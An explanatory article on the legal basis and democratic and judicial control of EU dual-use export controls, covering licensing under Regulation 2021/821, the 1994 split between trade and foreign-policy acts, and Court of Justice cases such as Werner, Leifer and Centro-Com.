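# Legal basis and democratic and judicial control of EU dual-use export controls

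## What are EU dual-use export controls, and who takes part in them?

Dual-use items are goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. Exporting the more sensitive ones from the European Union requires a licence under the Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2021/821), which has applied since 9 September 2021. Its articles, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* (2016), include in the definition anything that could help someone design, develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Dual-use items also include products with everyday uses, and *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation* (2021), by Mark Bromley and Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the examples of software for self-driving cars and chemicals for toothpaste. Most of the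 trade is harmless, and the controls are meant to identify the harmful part without delaying the rest.

The EU writes the rules and keeps the common list of controlled items, but only the 27 member states issue licences, each for its own exporters. Much of the legal argument over these controls comes from this division of responsibility.

### One export, step by step

Suppose a German company sells a high-precision milling machine to an Indian engineering firm that wants to make turbine parts. The same machine could also make missile parts.

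The company first checks Annex I, the common list attached to the Regulation. It has over 1,800 entries in ten categories, including nuclear materials, electronics, computers, sensors and aerospace. Many entries set a technical threshold, so a very accurate machine needs a licence but a slightly less accurate one does not. The thresholds usually change once a year, and the current version took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). If the machine is on the list, the company needs a licence to export it to any country outside the EU, including friendly ones.

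A machine that is not listed in Annex I still needs an export licence if the authorities tell the company that they suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. Lawyers call this a catch-all control. A company that already knows of such a use must report it.

The legal definition of an export covers shipping goods out of the EU through customs, re-export (sending on goods that came from outside the EU), sending goods abroad for processing, and electronic transmission. If a German company emails controlled design files to a firm in India, it has exported them. It has also made an export if it leaves the files on a server for the Indian firm to open, or if one of its engineers describes the controlled technology over the telephone. Sales between member states are mostly unrestricted, apart from a short list of very sensitive items in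 Annex IV, but the invoice must carry a warning that the item needs a licence to leave the EU.

This definition is hard to apply to cloud storage. Member states disagree about whether the server's location matters when a company uploads controlled files, and about how securely the company must keep them. In 2016 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed stating in the definition that an upload needs no licence. Bromley and Brockmann report that governments could not agree on this, and the definition stayed as it was. The preamble only encourages states to use broad licences for cloud transfers and to interpret the rules consistently.

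The exporter must get the licence. For goods, the exporter is whoever holds the contract with the foreign buyer and has the power to decide to send the goods out of the EU. For software and technology sent electronically, it is whoever decides to transmit them. A traveller carrying a controlled item in a suitcase can also be an exporter. The exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it resides or has its seat, and that authority decides. For the milling machine, this is Germany's Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, even if the machine is in a Czech warehouse. In that case the German office has to consult its Czech counterpart, which has ten working days to object, and a Czech objection binds Germany.

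The application must give complete information on the end-user, the country of destination and the end use, normally with a formal end-use statement. The office then weighs the Regulation's open-ended list of considerations, which includes commitments under international export control regimes (informal groups of states that agree lists of sensitive items), sanctions, national foreign and security policy, and the risk that the buyer will divert the machine to someone else. The office must also check whether another member state has already refused an essentially identical sale. If one has, Germany must consult it, but may still approve the sale if it explains its decision to the other governments and the Commission.

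The time it takes to process an application depends on the country. The European Parliament wanted a 30-day limit, but member states considered an EU-wide deadline unworkable because their practices and resources differ so much, and the final text does not include one.

If Germany grants the licence, it is valid throughout the customs territory of the EU, usually for up to two years. The machine can leave through Hamburg, Rotterdam or Trieste, and the exporter shows the licence to customs at the port. If the machine goes through Rotterdam and the Dutch authorities suspect that Germany overlooked something, they can hold the shipment. They then have to ask Germany, which has ten working days to reply (30 in exceptional cases). If Germany stands by its licence or doesn't answer, the Dutch must release the machine.

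If Germany refuses an export licence, it notifies the other member states and the Commission. The refusal stays on file and is reviewed every three years, and the company can challenge it in a German court.

The company in this example applied for an individual licence, which covers one exporter and one end-user or consignee. The official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, lists four other types:

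- A global licence also goes to one exporter, but can cover many items, countries and end-users. The exporter normally needs an internal compliance programme, meaning its own procedures for vetting customers and uses.
- A large project licence covers a single big undertaking, such as the building of a power plant, generally for up to four years.
- A Union general licence is open to every exporter who meets its conditions, with no individual application.
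- A national general licence works in a similar way for exporters in the member state that issues it.

There are eight Union general licences. Companies use EU001 most. It covers exports of most listed items to the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. If the buyer had been in Japan, the German company would normally only have had to notify its authority that it was using EU001.

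### How much trade passes through the system

Member states authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, up from €71 billion in 2023, according to the latest available figures, from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The 2024 total equals 3% of all EU goods exports. The value of what companies actually shipped may differ a lot, because global licences account for €36.5 billion of the total and most of them carry estimated or open-ended values.

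The breakdown by number is quite different from the breakdown by value. The European Commission recorded 133,470 authorisations and notifications, of which 89,388 fell under Union general licences and 23,406 under national general ones. In roughly 85% of cases, the exporter therefore relied on a standing permission, and no official assessed the particular sale beforehand. The 18,549 individual licences were worth €24 billion.

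Refusals are rare. Member states reported 487 in 2024, worth €0.2 billion in total. Even if all of them had concerned individual licences, that would be about one decision in forty. The controls probably prevent more trade than these refusals, since a company that expects to be refused may drop the sale without applying. The Commission publishes total applications only for cyber-surveillance items (tools for covertly monitoring people through their communications and data). Member states received 320 applications for these items in 2024, granted 293 licences and refused 13.

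Items that require a licence can still be exported. China was the largest destination for individual licences, with €9.6 billion or 36% of their value, compared with about 10% each for the United States and South Korea.

Only the equivalent of 415 full-time officials work on these controls across the EU. Member states reported 270 infringements and imposed 144 penalties or fines in the same year.

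### Who makes the rules

The EU can act only where its treaties give it the power to. The treaty article that allows it to adopt a measure is that measure's legal basis. *The Legal Base*, from the University of Portsmouth, explains that this article also determines which procedure the institutions follow, and so how much influence each of them has. The preamble of the Dual-Use Regulation, in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/821* (2021), cites Article 207(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 207, in the part of the treaty headed *The Union's External Action*, governs the common commercial policy, which is the EU's trade policy towards the rest of the world. Its first paragraph expressly mentions export policy.

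Trade policy is an exclusive competence of the EU, which means that "only the Union may legislate and adopt legally binding acts" (Article 2(1) TFEU, quoted by the EU judge Allan Rosas in *The Enlarged Scope of the EU's Common Commercial Policy*, 2019). The 27 national licensing offices can still make decisions because the same paragraph lets member states act where the EU empowers them or where they are implementing EU law. The German office that rules on the milling machine is applying an EU regulation, and a member state needs permission in EU law to add controls of its own.

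Laws under Article 207(2) go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission makes a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council must both adopt it, as the European Citizens' Initiative's *EU competences* sets out. EU citizens elect members of Parliament directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the 27 governments. The European Council, the summit of national leaders, is a different body and does not legislate. The procedure can be slow. The Commission proposed the present Regulation in September 2016, Parliament adopted its amendments in January 2018, the Council settled its position in June 2019, and the two sides reached a deal in November 2020. The 30-day deadline and the cloud exemption were both dropped during this process.

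In this procedure the Council votes by qualified majority. A proposal from the Commission passes if at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) vote for it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council's explainer, *Qualified majority*, adds that an abstention counts as a vote against and that a blocking minority based on population needs at least four states. Germany, France and Italy together therefore could not block a law that every other government supported.

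In foreign policy, by contrast, the Council mostly decides by unanimity, so any one government can veto a measure. A reluctant government can also abstain without blocking the decision, according to the Council of the EU's *Unanimity*. The Commission, which proposes trade laws, has no general right to propose legal acts in foreign policy.

Once a regulation is in force, the Commission has three main jobs. It updates Annex I through acts that Parliament or the Council can block. It chairs the Dual-Use Coordination Group, where officials from every member state discuss how to apply the rules. It also reports to Parliament and the Council each year. National authorities license exports, inspect companies, check goods at the border and punish breaches. Each member state sets its own penalties.

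An exporter can challenge the refusal of a licence in the courts of the member state that refused it. If the case depends on what the Regulation means, the national court can ask the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg for a preliminary ruling, which is binding on it. The Court of Justice can also annul EU measures, including an unlawful change to Annex I, although its powers over foreign policy are much narrower. It does not decide whether a particular company should get a licence.

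### Why the treaty article matters

A rule that blocks the export of a company's milling machine can be an EU trade measure, a national measure or a sanction. The company may notice little difference, but the treaty article behind the rule determines whether one government could have vetoed it, whether Parliament had a vote, and which court, if any, can strike it down.

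## Why do dual-use controls rest on trade powers?

The Council adopted the first common EU regime for dual-use exports on 19 December 1994. The governments agreed that they needed common rules but not on which powers the rules came under, so they divided the regime between two legal acts, one based on trade powers and the other on foreign-policy powers. Two court judgments in 1995 weakened the case for this division. In 2000 the Council put the whole regime under the trade article, where it has stayed.

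### The compromise of 1994

Before the EU had common rules, exporters dealt almost entirely with national law. That became hard to sustain once the single market removed customs checks between member states in 1993. An exporter could send goods to the member state with the laxest rules and ship them abroad from there (Koutrakos, 2000, *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods*). Stricter states could prevent this only by restricting trade with other member states, which would have undone the single market.

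Common export controls under trade powers had a small precedent. In 1989, after an international conference on chemical weapons in Paris, the Council used the trade article to make every member state control exports of eight chemicals that can go into such weapons. Marauhn (1994), in *Strategische Ausfuhrbeschränkungen gegenüber Drittstaaten im Lichte des Gemeinschaftsrechts*, a German study of strategic export restrictions, considers this an important step towards a common regime. In August 1992 the Commission proposed such a regime for dual-use goods in general. It wanted to base the rules on Article 113 of the European Community treaty, the trade article that preceded today's Article 207 TFEU, and to put the lists of controlled goods in a second regulation.

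The European Parliament approved the draft in September 1993 and asked the Council to consult it again before making any major change. The negotiations among the governments went badly, however. According to Marauhn, differences between national licensing procedures were a smaller obstacle than political disagreement over who had the power to act, what the licensing criteria should be and what should go on the lists.

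The Commission and the Council disagreed about who had the power to act because they defined trade policy differently. The Commission counted any measure that regulates trade with non-member countries, whatever its purpose. The Council counted only measures that aim to influence the volume or flow of trade. The two institutions had already argued for these positions in the late 1970s, in a case about an international agreement on natural rubber. If a government bans the export of a dual-use furnace to hinder a foreign missile programme, the ban is foreign policy on the Council's test, and the government can act alone. On the Commission's test it is trade policy, and because the Community's power over trade is exclusive, the government needs its permission.

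By April 1994 the Commission and the governments had found a way to avoid the question. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994) rests on Article 113 and contains the licensing rules: who needs a licence, which member state grants it, and the principle that it is valid throughout the Community. The lists went into the Council of the European Union's *Decision 1994/942* (1994), which lawyers usually cite as 94/942/CFSP. It rests on Article J.3 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), a foreign-policy article. Its five annexes cover:

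- the controlled goods;
- the friendly destinations for which states could use simplified licences;
- the criteria for granting a licence;
- very sensitive goods that needed a licence even between member states;
- goods for which particular states could require such an internal licence.

Article 3 of the regulation required a licence for the goods in Annex I to the decision, so without that annex only the catch-all control and national measures would have remained. The Council described the two acts as "an integrated system". It justified the split in the regulation's preamble by calling decisions on the contents of the lists "of a strategic nature" and therefore, in its view, a matter for the member states.

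The split determined how ministers voted. They could change the licensing rules by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission. Changing a list required unanimity, so one government could block adding or removing an item. The Council of the European Union amended the lists nine times between 1995 and 1998, each time by another foreign-policy decision, beginning with *Council Decision of 10 April 1995 amending Decision 94/942/CFSP* (1995). The Commission had no exclusive right to propose these changes, and Parliament had almost no say in them.

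The treaty also kept the Court of Justice out of foreign policy. This mattered most for the licensing criteria, which were in a foreign-policy decision. If an exporter believed that an authority had misused the criteria to refuse a licence and protect a local competitor, a national court could ask the Court of Justice to interpret the regulation but not the criteria.

Koutrakos argues that the governments chose this arrangement to keep their veto and their freedom from judicial review, and he calls it fundamentally flawed. The criteria were vague, and without Community supervision a government could bend them to favour its own exporters. An exporter refused a licence would lose the legal protection that Community law normally gives. He also thought the arrangement conflicted with the treaty, under which foreign-policy measures were not to affect Community law.

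Koutrakos also doubted that the arrangement would keep the Court out. The regulation could not operate without the criteria, so he thought the Court should treat them as part of the regulation and interpret them. He relied partly on a 1998 judgment about airport transit visas, in which the Commission had challenged a measure that the Council had adopted outside Community law. The Court accepted that it had the power to decide whether the measure should have been a Community act, but dismissed the challenge. The judgment supports Koutrakos on the Court's power to police the boundary between the two sets of powers. It is less clear that the Court could also interpret criteria that the Council had validly placed on the foreign-policy side.

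Governments also gained from the regulation. Under Article 5, a state could control any dual-use item that was not on the common list. Under Article 10, a state could, in exceptional circumstances, stop goods passing through its territory that another state had licensed for export, if it thought the export was contrary to its essential foreign-policy or security interests. The Commission gained less, since it could only propose changes to the licensing rules and chair a coordinating group of national officials.

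### *Werner*: a furnace for Libya

In February 1994, German courts in Frankfurt and Darmstadt had already independently asked the Court of Justice the question that the governments had avoided, whether Germany still had the power to restrict dual-use exports. The Court answered both on 17 October 1995, three and a half months after the new regime began to apply. Because both disputes predated the regime, the judges relied on Article 113 and a general regulation on exports from 1969.

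The Frankfurt case reached the European Court of Justice as *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995). Werner, a German company, had installed a repair shop with a foundry in Libya between 1979 and 1982. It later received an order for a vacuum-induction furnace for Libya and applied for an export licence in 1991. That September, the German government added vacuum furnaces that can work above 800°C to its national control list, but only for exports to Libya. The economics ministry said it wanted to keep such equipment out of Libya's missile programme.

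The licensing office refused. German law allowed restrictions on foreign trade to guarantee the country's security, to prevent a disturbance to the peaceful coexistence of nations, or to prevent serious disruption of Germany's foreign relations. Werner objected, lost, and sued in the administrative court in Frankfurt. The judges thought the office seemed more worried about Germany's reputation than about public security. If so, the refusal was a foreign-policy measure, which Germany had the power to take unless the common commercial policy also covered trade measures with mainly foreign-policy aims. The judges asked the Court of Justice whether Article 113 ruled out the German licence requirement.

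In paragraphs 8 to 12 the Court dealt with the scope of trade policy. It started from the text of Article 113, which names export policy as part of the common commercial policy. It held that the common commercial policy must be read broadly, because differences in how states handled parts of their foreign trade would disturb trade inside the Community. A measure that prevents or restricts exports therefore cannot be excluded from trade policy "on the ground that it has foreign policy and security objectives". Otherwise a state could set the limits of the common policy itself by citing its own foreign-policy or security needs. Since the treaty had transferred full responsibility for trade policy to the Community, a state could take its own trade measures only with specific Community authorisation.

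This was close to the Commission's old test, and it meant that Germany needed an authorisation. The Court found one in the 1969 regulation. Article 1 frees exports from quantitative restrictions, but Article 11 lets a state impose them for reasons that include public security. Germany argued that the regulation did not apply because a licence requirement was not a quantitative restriction. The Court disagreed because a licence requirement can lead to a ban, as it had for Werner, and because the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on world trade, also treats export licences as restrictions.

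That left the question of whether good foreign relations are part of public security. A recent precedent was the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991). Richardt ran a French company that had sold a Moscow purchasing agency a unit for producing bubble memory, an early form of computer memory. After a flight from Paris was cancelled, the goods were sent by lorry to Luxembourg airport, where customs officers seized an etching machine in May 1985 because it had no Luxembourg transit licence. Richardt argued that the machine already had a Community transit document. The Court held that Luxembourg could still require its own licence for strategic goods, because public security covers both a state's internal and external security. But it warned that confiscation might be disproportionate if sending the machine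 back to France would be enough.

*Richardt* concerned Article 36 of the treaty, which lists the permitted exceptions to free movement of goods between member states. In paragraphs 24 to 29 of *Werner*, the Court applied the same definition of public security to exports, reasoning that a narrower one would have let states restrict trade with each other more than trade with non-member countries. It also found foreign policy and security hard to separate, and agreed with its Advocate General (the adviser who gives the Court an independent opinion) that no state's security is independent of that of the international community. A risk of serious disturbance to a state's foreign relations can therefore affect its security.

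The Court of Justice left it to the Frankfurt court to apply this to the furnace. It remarked only that nobody disputed that sending goods with military uses to a country at war could affect the exporting state's security. It ruled that Community law did not prevent Germany from requiring a licence if this was necessary to avoid a risk of serious disturbance to its foreign relations which might affect its public security.

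### *Leifer*: exports to Iraq

The Darmstadt case was a criminal trial that led to the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Criminal proceedings against Peter Leifer and others* (1995). Prosecutors had charged Leifer and two other men with supplying Iraq with equipment, parts and chemicals without the necessary licences between 1984 and 1988, during its war with Iran. In its questions to the European Court, the trial court mentioned phosphorus oxychloride, an ingredient for nerve agents. The trial court was unsure whether the men had committed a crime, because if Germany had lost the power to require these licences, it could not punish anyone for exporting without them.

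The Court of Justice repeated that only the Community could restrict dual-use exports or authorise states to do so. It added that products with military uses fall under trade policy like any others. Leifer argued that a state could restrict exports only to protect its own security, and only when the goods were for strategic use. The Court rejected this for the reasons it gave in *Werner*. Because Article 11 of the 1969 regulation already covered the German rules, the Court saw no need to consider the treaty's exceptions for arms production and for war or serious international tension.

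*Leifer* goes further than *Werner* on what a state may demand of an exporter. The Darmstadt court asked whether an authority could require applicants to prove that their goods were for civil use, and whether it could refuse a licence simply because the goods were objectively suitable for military use. The Court held that a state may rely on Article 11 only as far as necessary, because the article is an exception to the freedom to export. A national court must check that a restriction is suitable and necessary, and that no milder one would achieve the same result.

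But the Court also gave the authorities discretion. If exports could threaten a state's security, it can be proportionate to make the applicant prove civil use, or to refuse a licence because the goods are suitable for military use, for example when the political situation in the destination country is dangerous. This puts a heavy burden on exporters, who have to prove how a foreign customer will use the goods, while the authority does not have to show that the customer plans any military use.

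The Court left criminal penalties to the member states, as long as they were proportionate to the security aim. It told the national court to consider the kind of goods, the circumstances of the offence and whether the exporter had acted in good faith.

### How much did the judgments change?

Writing before the judgments, Marauhn expected the Court to insist on exclusive competence, or at least argued that it should. He reasoned that if any foreign-policy motive could take a measure out of Article 113, governments could undermine the single market and would be tempted to abuse the exception. The Court reasoned in much the same way, but it gave governments more latitude under the public-security exception than he did. Marauhn thought only two of the three purposes in the German law, national security and the peaceful coexistence of nations, could justify a restriction. He thought the third,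 preventing harm to foreign relations, was not linked directly enough to security, and that some refusals on that ground might do more to protect Germany's image than its security.

Werner would probably have won on Marauhn's reading if the Frankfurt judges had been right about the office's motives. The Court, however, only required Germany to show a risk of serious disturbance to its foreign relations that could affect its security. A government can make that argument about most sales of sensitive equipment to a hostile or unstable country.

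Another difficulty is that the Court required little for an authorisation to count as "specific". Article 11 of the 1969 regulation names no product or country. Marauhn had pointed out that the article simply borrows the wording of Article 36, and he thought it had no bearing on how the treaties divide power between the Community and its members. Koutrakos notes that the Court had not been entirely consistent about how specific an authorisation must be. It accepted a broad one for British oil exports in 1986 but was stricter in another case two years later.

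Even so, after the judgments Germany could no longer claim to be using a power of its own when it controlled dual-use exports. Its licence requirement depended on a Community regulation, which the Community legislature could amend and the Court could interpret. Exporters could also ask national judges to review whether a licence refusal was proportionate under Community law.

Koutrakos defends both judgments and *Richardt* as showing "a remarkable sense of balance". He argues that the Court protected the common trade policy while still letting each state judge the threats to its own security. He wanted to answer governments that feared judicial interference in foreign policy if the 1994 split ended. His other evidence includes cases on sanctions against Serbia and Montenegro, in which the Court was reluctant to narrow what the UN Security Council had decided. In a case on Greece's embargo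 against Macedonia, Advocate General Francis Jacobs described security as "a matter of perception rather than hard fact", which leaves judges little to review. Greece lifted the embargo before the Court could rule, so the opinion shows only one influential adviser's view.

### One regulation under the trade article

The common regime has rested on these legal bases since 1994:

| Act | Legal basis | Vote in the Council | Role of Parliament |
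|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 3381/94 (licensing rules) | Article 113, trade | Qualified majority | Opinion only |
| Decision 94/942/CFSP (lists and criteria) | Article J.3 TEU, foreign policy | Unanimity | Marginal |
| Regulation 1334/2000 | Article 133, trade | Qualified majority | No power to amend or block |
| Regulation 428/2009 | Article 133, trade | Qualified majority | No power to amend or block |
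| Regulation 2021/821 | Article 207(2) TFEU, trade | Qualified majority | Legislates jointly with the Council |

Article 113 became Article 133 when the Treaty of Amsterdam renumbered the articles in 1999, and its role in dual-use controls did not change.

The Council and the Commission had agreed in 1994 to review the regime after two years, which led to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation (EC) setting up a Community regime* (1998). The Commission was satisfied that dual-use goods now moved freely inside the Community but thought the export side was working badly. National authorities issued many different licences, often for the same destinations but with slightly different coverage, and customs officers could not manage them routinely.

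The Commission read *Werner* and *Leifer* as having "clearly established exclusive Community competence" and proposed moving the lists and criteria into a regulation under the trade article. To reassure governments, it would leave licences for sensitive destinations with national authorities. It also wanted a group of national experts to prepare updates to the control list for the Commission to enact.

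The governments received the practical changes fairly well but resisted the single legal basis. According to Koutrakos, they wanted to remain responsible for authorising their own exports and feared that the Court would intrude on foreign policy. But the two judgments had left them with a weak legal argument, and they eventually gave way. On 22 June 2000, the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000*, which rests on Article 133 alone and includes the lists and the licensing criteria.

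Individual governments lost power as a result. A government that opposed a change to the list could now be outvoted. The Court of Justice gained jurisdiction over the lists and the criteria, and the Commission gained the sole right to propose changes to them. Transit states could no longer permanently block an export that another state had licensed, but they could still hold the goods while they consulted that state, as the Dutch authorities can today when the German milling machine arrives in Rotterdam.

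Governments kept considerable power, however. They still decided on licence applications, and they had to update the list in line with their commitments in the export control regimes, where they negotiate as states and each has to agree. They also weakened several of the Commission's proposals. The Commission had wanted states to control unlisted items only "exceptionally", for reasons of national security, and to say how long the measure would last. The Council dropped the "exceptionally" condition and the time limit requirement, and it allowed such controls for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission had also wanted to abolish nearly all licences for trade between member states, but governments kept the right to control some of these transfers.

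Parliament gained no formal power over dual-use controls in 2000. The preamble to that year's regulation records only that Parliament "expressed its views" in a resolution of April 1999, which the Council was free to ignore.

The Council adopted Regulation 428/2009 in May 2009, but it changed the balance very little. The Council recast the 2000 regulation for clarity after amending it many times, and kept the same trade article. The consolidated version on Eurlexa (2014) still contains a recital under which states retain their right to control some transfers inside the Community "pending a greater degree of harmonisation". The Council had used nearly the same words in 1994 and 2000.

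The Lisbon Treaty made the larger change seven months later. It took effect on 1 December 2009 and replaced Article 133 with Article 207 TFEU, which brought trade laws under the ordinary legislative procedure. Parliament now had to agree to any new dual-use regulation and to any amendment of the basic rules. Governments had accepted the trade article in 2000, when it gave Parliament no vote, and nine years later that choice made Parliament a co-legislator on export controls. If the lists and criteria had still been in a foreign-policy decision, the new procedure would not have applied to them.

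Parliament and the Council used the new procedure to amend the 2009 regulation in 2011 and 2014, and then to rewrite the whole regime after a Commission proposal in 2016. The European Commission (2016) repeated its earlier finding that the regime's legal foundations were solid, but argued that the controls had to keep up with changes in technology, the economy and politics. The Council could not settle the text among governments alone, as it had in 2000 and 2009. In July 2020, almost four years after the proposal, its officials were still circulating a draft mandate for negotiations with Parliament (Council of the European Union, *Recast of Regulation 428/2009*, 2020). The two institutions adopted the recast the following year as Regulation 2021/821.

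## Where does the line between trade and foreign policy run today?

The Council and Parliament based the 2021 regulation on the trade article, but their choice does not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A government or an EU institution can ask the Court to annul an act it thinks rests on the wrong article. Since *Werner* and *Leifer*, the Court has treated controls on dual-use exports as trade policy. The line is harder to place for arms, technical help given abroad and measures against a single country. In 2026 Hungary and Slovakia sued over a ban on Russian gas that rests partly on trade powers, and their cases may force the Court to say more about where the line runs.

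### Aim and content

The Court chooses a measure's legal basis by comparing its aim and content with the available treaty articles. Lawyers call this the centre-of-gravity test. If a measure has one main aim and another that is only incidental, the Court chooses the article that matches the main aim.

Sometimes a measure has two aims and neither is incidental to the other. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2006) concerned the Rotterdam Convention, under which countries must be asked for their consent before they receive certain hazardous chemicals. The Council had approved the convention under the environment article alone. The Court found that the convention regulated trade as much as it protected the environment, and annulled the approval because the Council had not also used the trade article.

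An EU act can rest on two treaty articles only if their procedures are compatible, as the Court held in *Titanium Dioxide* (1991). Vroege (2024) explains in *A constitutional perspective on EU arms controls* that the procedures for trade and foreign policy are incompatible because only trade laws need Parliament's agreement. Legislators must therefore base an act on one or the other, or split it into two acts, as the Council did with dual-use goods in 1994.

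The Court has a more specific test for trade policy, which Segura-Serrano (2017) takes from Opinion 2/15, the Court's 2017 ruling on a trade agreement with Singapore. An EU act belongs to trade policy if it relates specifically to trade with non-EU countries, rather than merely having a side effect on it. This means that the act must be essentially intended to promote, facilitate or govern that trade, and must have direct and immediate effects on it.

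According to vLex's *Opinion 2/15 (EU–Singapore Free Trade Agreement)*, a summary of the ruling, trade policy also covers measures with non-commercial aims, such as development or environmental protection, if they affect trade directly and immediately. The test does exclude some areas, such as investment other than direct investment, which the Court held was outside the EU's exclusive trade power.

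A licence requirement for the German milling machine clearly falls under trade policy, because it governs exports to non-EU countries and the sale cannot go ahead if the licensing office refuses.

### The small-arms case and Article 40

Until 2009 the treaties favoured the trade side. In July 2002 the Council adopted a foreign-policy act against the spread of small arms, and in 2004 it adopted a decision under that act to support a moratorium on such weapons in West Africa. The Commission sued, arguing that this was development policy. The CJEU annulled the decision in its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-91/05* (2008), finding that it pursued both security and development, because preventing instability in poor countries can remove obstacles to their economic and social progress.

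The CJEU then decided the case under Article 47 of the old EU treaty. It read the article as barring the Council from using a foreign-policy basis for a measure that it could adopt under the Community treaty, even if the measure's foreign-policy aims were just as important as its other aims. Export controls therefore had to be based on the trade article whenever they could be.

The Lisbon Treaty replaced Article 47 with Article 40 TEU. Article 40 still bars foreign-policy measures from affecting the procedures and powers of other EU policies, including trade, but it also bars trade measures from encroaching on foreign policy. *Small Arms Judgment in an Age of Constitutional Turmoil* argued that this change made the Court's reading of Article 47 obsolete and put the two fields on an equal legal footing.

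Article 40 protects both fields but contains no criterion for telling them apart. A measure's aims do little to distinguish them, because Article 21 TEU sets a single list of objectives for all EU external action, and the trade article refers back to it. Preserving peace and protecting the EU's security are therefore proper aims of trade policy too. Viktor Szép and Lukas Schaupp observe in *Energy Sanctions Reloaded* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the Court has avoided relying on Article 40 in its recent rulings on legal basis.

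The Court of Justice still weighs a measure's aim and content to determine its legal basis. In 2018 it annulled a Council decision about a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan because the Council had added a foreign-policy article to the legal basis, which required unanimity. The Court treated the agreement's foreign-policy clauses as incidental because most of the agreement concerned trade and development. This test works when one field clearly dominates. If the small-arms case came back today and the Court again found two equal aims, it could no longer simply prefer development policy, and it is unclear what it would do.

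### *Centro-Com*: can a state use its own foreign-policy powers?

Article 40 divides powers between two parts of the EU. *Centro-Com* (C-124/95, 1997) is the leading case on a related question, how far a member state's own foreign policy has to respect EU trade rules.

In 1992 the UN banned trade with Serbia and Montenegro, except in medical goods. The Community carried out the ban through a regulation under the trade article. Centro-Com, an Italian company, sold medical goods to Montenegro with UN approval and an Italian export licence, and expected payment from a Yugoslav account at a London bank. The Bank of England had to approve such payments. It refused because, under a recent change of policy, it released money only for medical goods exported from Britain.

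The first British court to hear the case sided with the Bank. It accepted that the Bank's only aim was to make the UN sanctions harder to evade, and reasoned that the Community regulation was mainly meant to implement those sanctions rather than to establish a common trade policy (*R v HM Treasury and another, ex parte Centro-Com Srl*, vLex).

On appeal, the case went to the Court of Justice, which disagreed. It accepted that member states had kept their powers over foreign and security policy, but held that they must exercise those powers consistently with Community law. Blocking payment for goods restricts their export, so Britain needed a justification under the trade rules. It could not rely on public security, because Italy had already checked these exports under the common regulation and Britain had to trust those checks.

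The judgment limits how a state may act on its foreign policy but does not restrict the policy itself. Britain could still worry about evasion, but it had to address the problem through the common rules. It is less certain how far the judgment applies where no common rules exist, because the argument from trust depended on a regulation that already set out which exports were allowed.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-499/23* (2025) concerned Hungary's rules during the Covid-19 pandemic that required exporters of construction materials to notify the state, which could then buy the goods. Hungary argued that it was securing supplies for critical infrastructure. The CJEU held that Hungary had not shown a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. It also held that Hungary had infringed the EU's exclusive power over trade, because the rules also covered exports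 to non-EU countries.

In *Objectives, effects and legal admissibility of creating restrictions on export of goods*, Szydło (2025) explains that the general EU regulation on exports still has the public-security exception of its 1969 predecessor. The Court now reads that exception as strictly as the one for trade between member states, and it does not accept purely economic reasons. Szydło treats this as the first confirmation that the two exceptions are read alike, although the Court had already used the same definition of public security for exports in *Werner*. The Hungarian case ended differently from *Werner* because Hungary had a weak security argument about building materials, while Germany had a plausible one about a furnace for Libya.

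### Military equipment

Weapons have no civil use, so fighter jets and torpedoes are outside the Dual-Use Regulation. National authorities license their export under Common Position 2008/944/CFSP, a foreign-policy act the Council adopted in December 2008. It requires governments to assess each application against eight criteria, including sanctions, the security of other member states and respect for humanitarian law in the destination country.

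The separate treatment of arms exports is odd under the Court's trade test. An export licence for a tank governs trade as directly as one for a milling machine, and the Court held in *Leifer* that military uses do not take a product out of trade policy. The separate treatment owes a lot to Article 346(1)(b) TFEU, which lets a member state take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests connected with the production of, or trade in, arms, munitions and war material. Governments have long read this as leaving arms exports to them.

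The Court reads Article 346 narrowly, as an exception that a state has to justify in each case and that does not cover most dual-use items. In 2012 it considered the Finnish defence forces' purchase of a turntable for electromagnetic measurements, which also had possible civil uses. Finland could rely on Article 346 only if the turntable had been specially designed, or substantially modified, for military purposes. Its purchase by the armed forces was not enough.

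Vroege concludes that the Common Position is partly unlawful. In his view, foreign-policy acts should determine when and why states restrict arms exports, while trade law should govern how exporters and authorities apply the restrictions. The Common Position does both, so he thinks its rules on procedure encroach on the EU's exclusive trade power. His best evidence is that in 2013 the Council authorised member states to sign the Arms Trade Treaty, a UN treaty with much the same content, because some of its provisions fell under the EU's trade and internal-market powers.

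The evidence from the Arms Trade Treaty is persuasive, but Vroege's dividing line fits dual-use controls badly. Annex I and the licensing criteria help to determine when and why states restrict exports, and they have been in a trade regulation since 2000. If such questions belonged to foreign policy, the Council's 1994 arrangement would have been right. Vroege in effect replies that the Dual-Use Regulation mostly harmonises procedure and leaves the security judgement to national authorities. This is true of individual licences but much less true of the Annex I list, which every member state must apply.

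### Technical assistance

An engineer can fly abroad to repair a centrifuge or train its operators without exporting any goods. The Council covered this kind of help in a separate foreign-policy act, Joint Action 2000/401/CFSP, on 22 June 2000, the same day it put the rest of the dual-use regime under the trade article. Member states had to control technical assistance outside the Community if it was intended for weapons of mass destruction, and had to consider controls on assistance for military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

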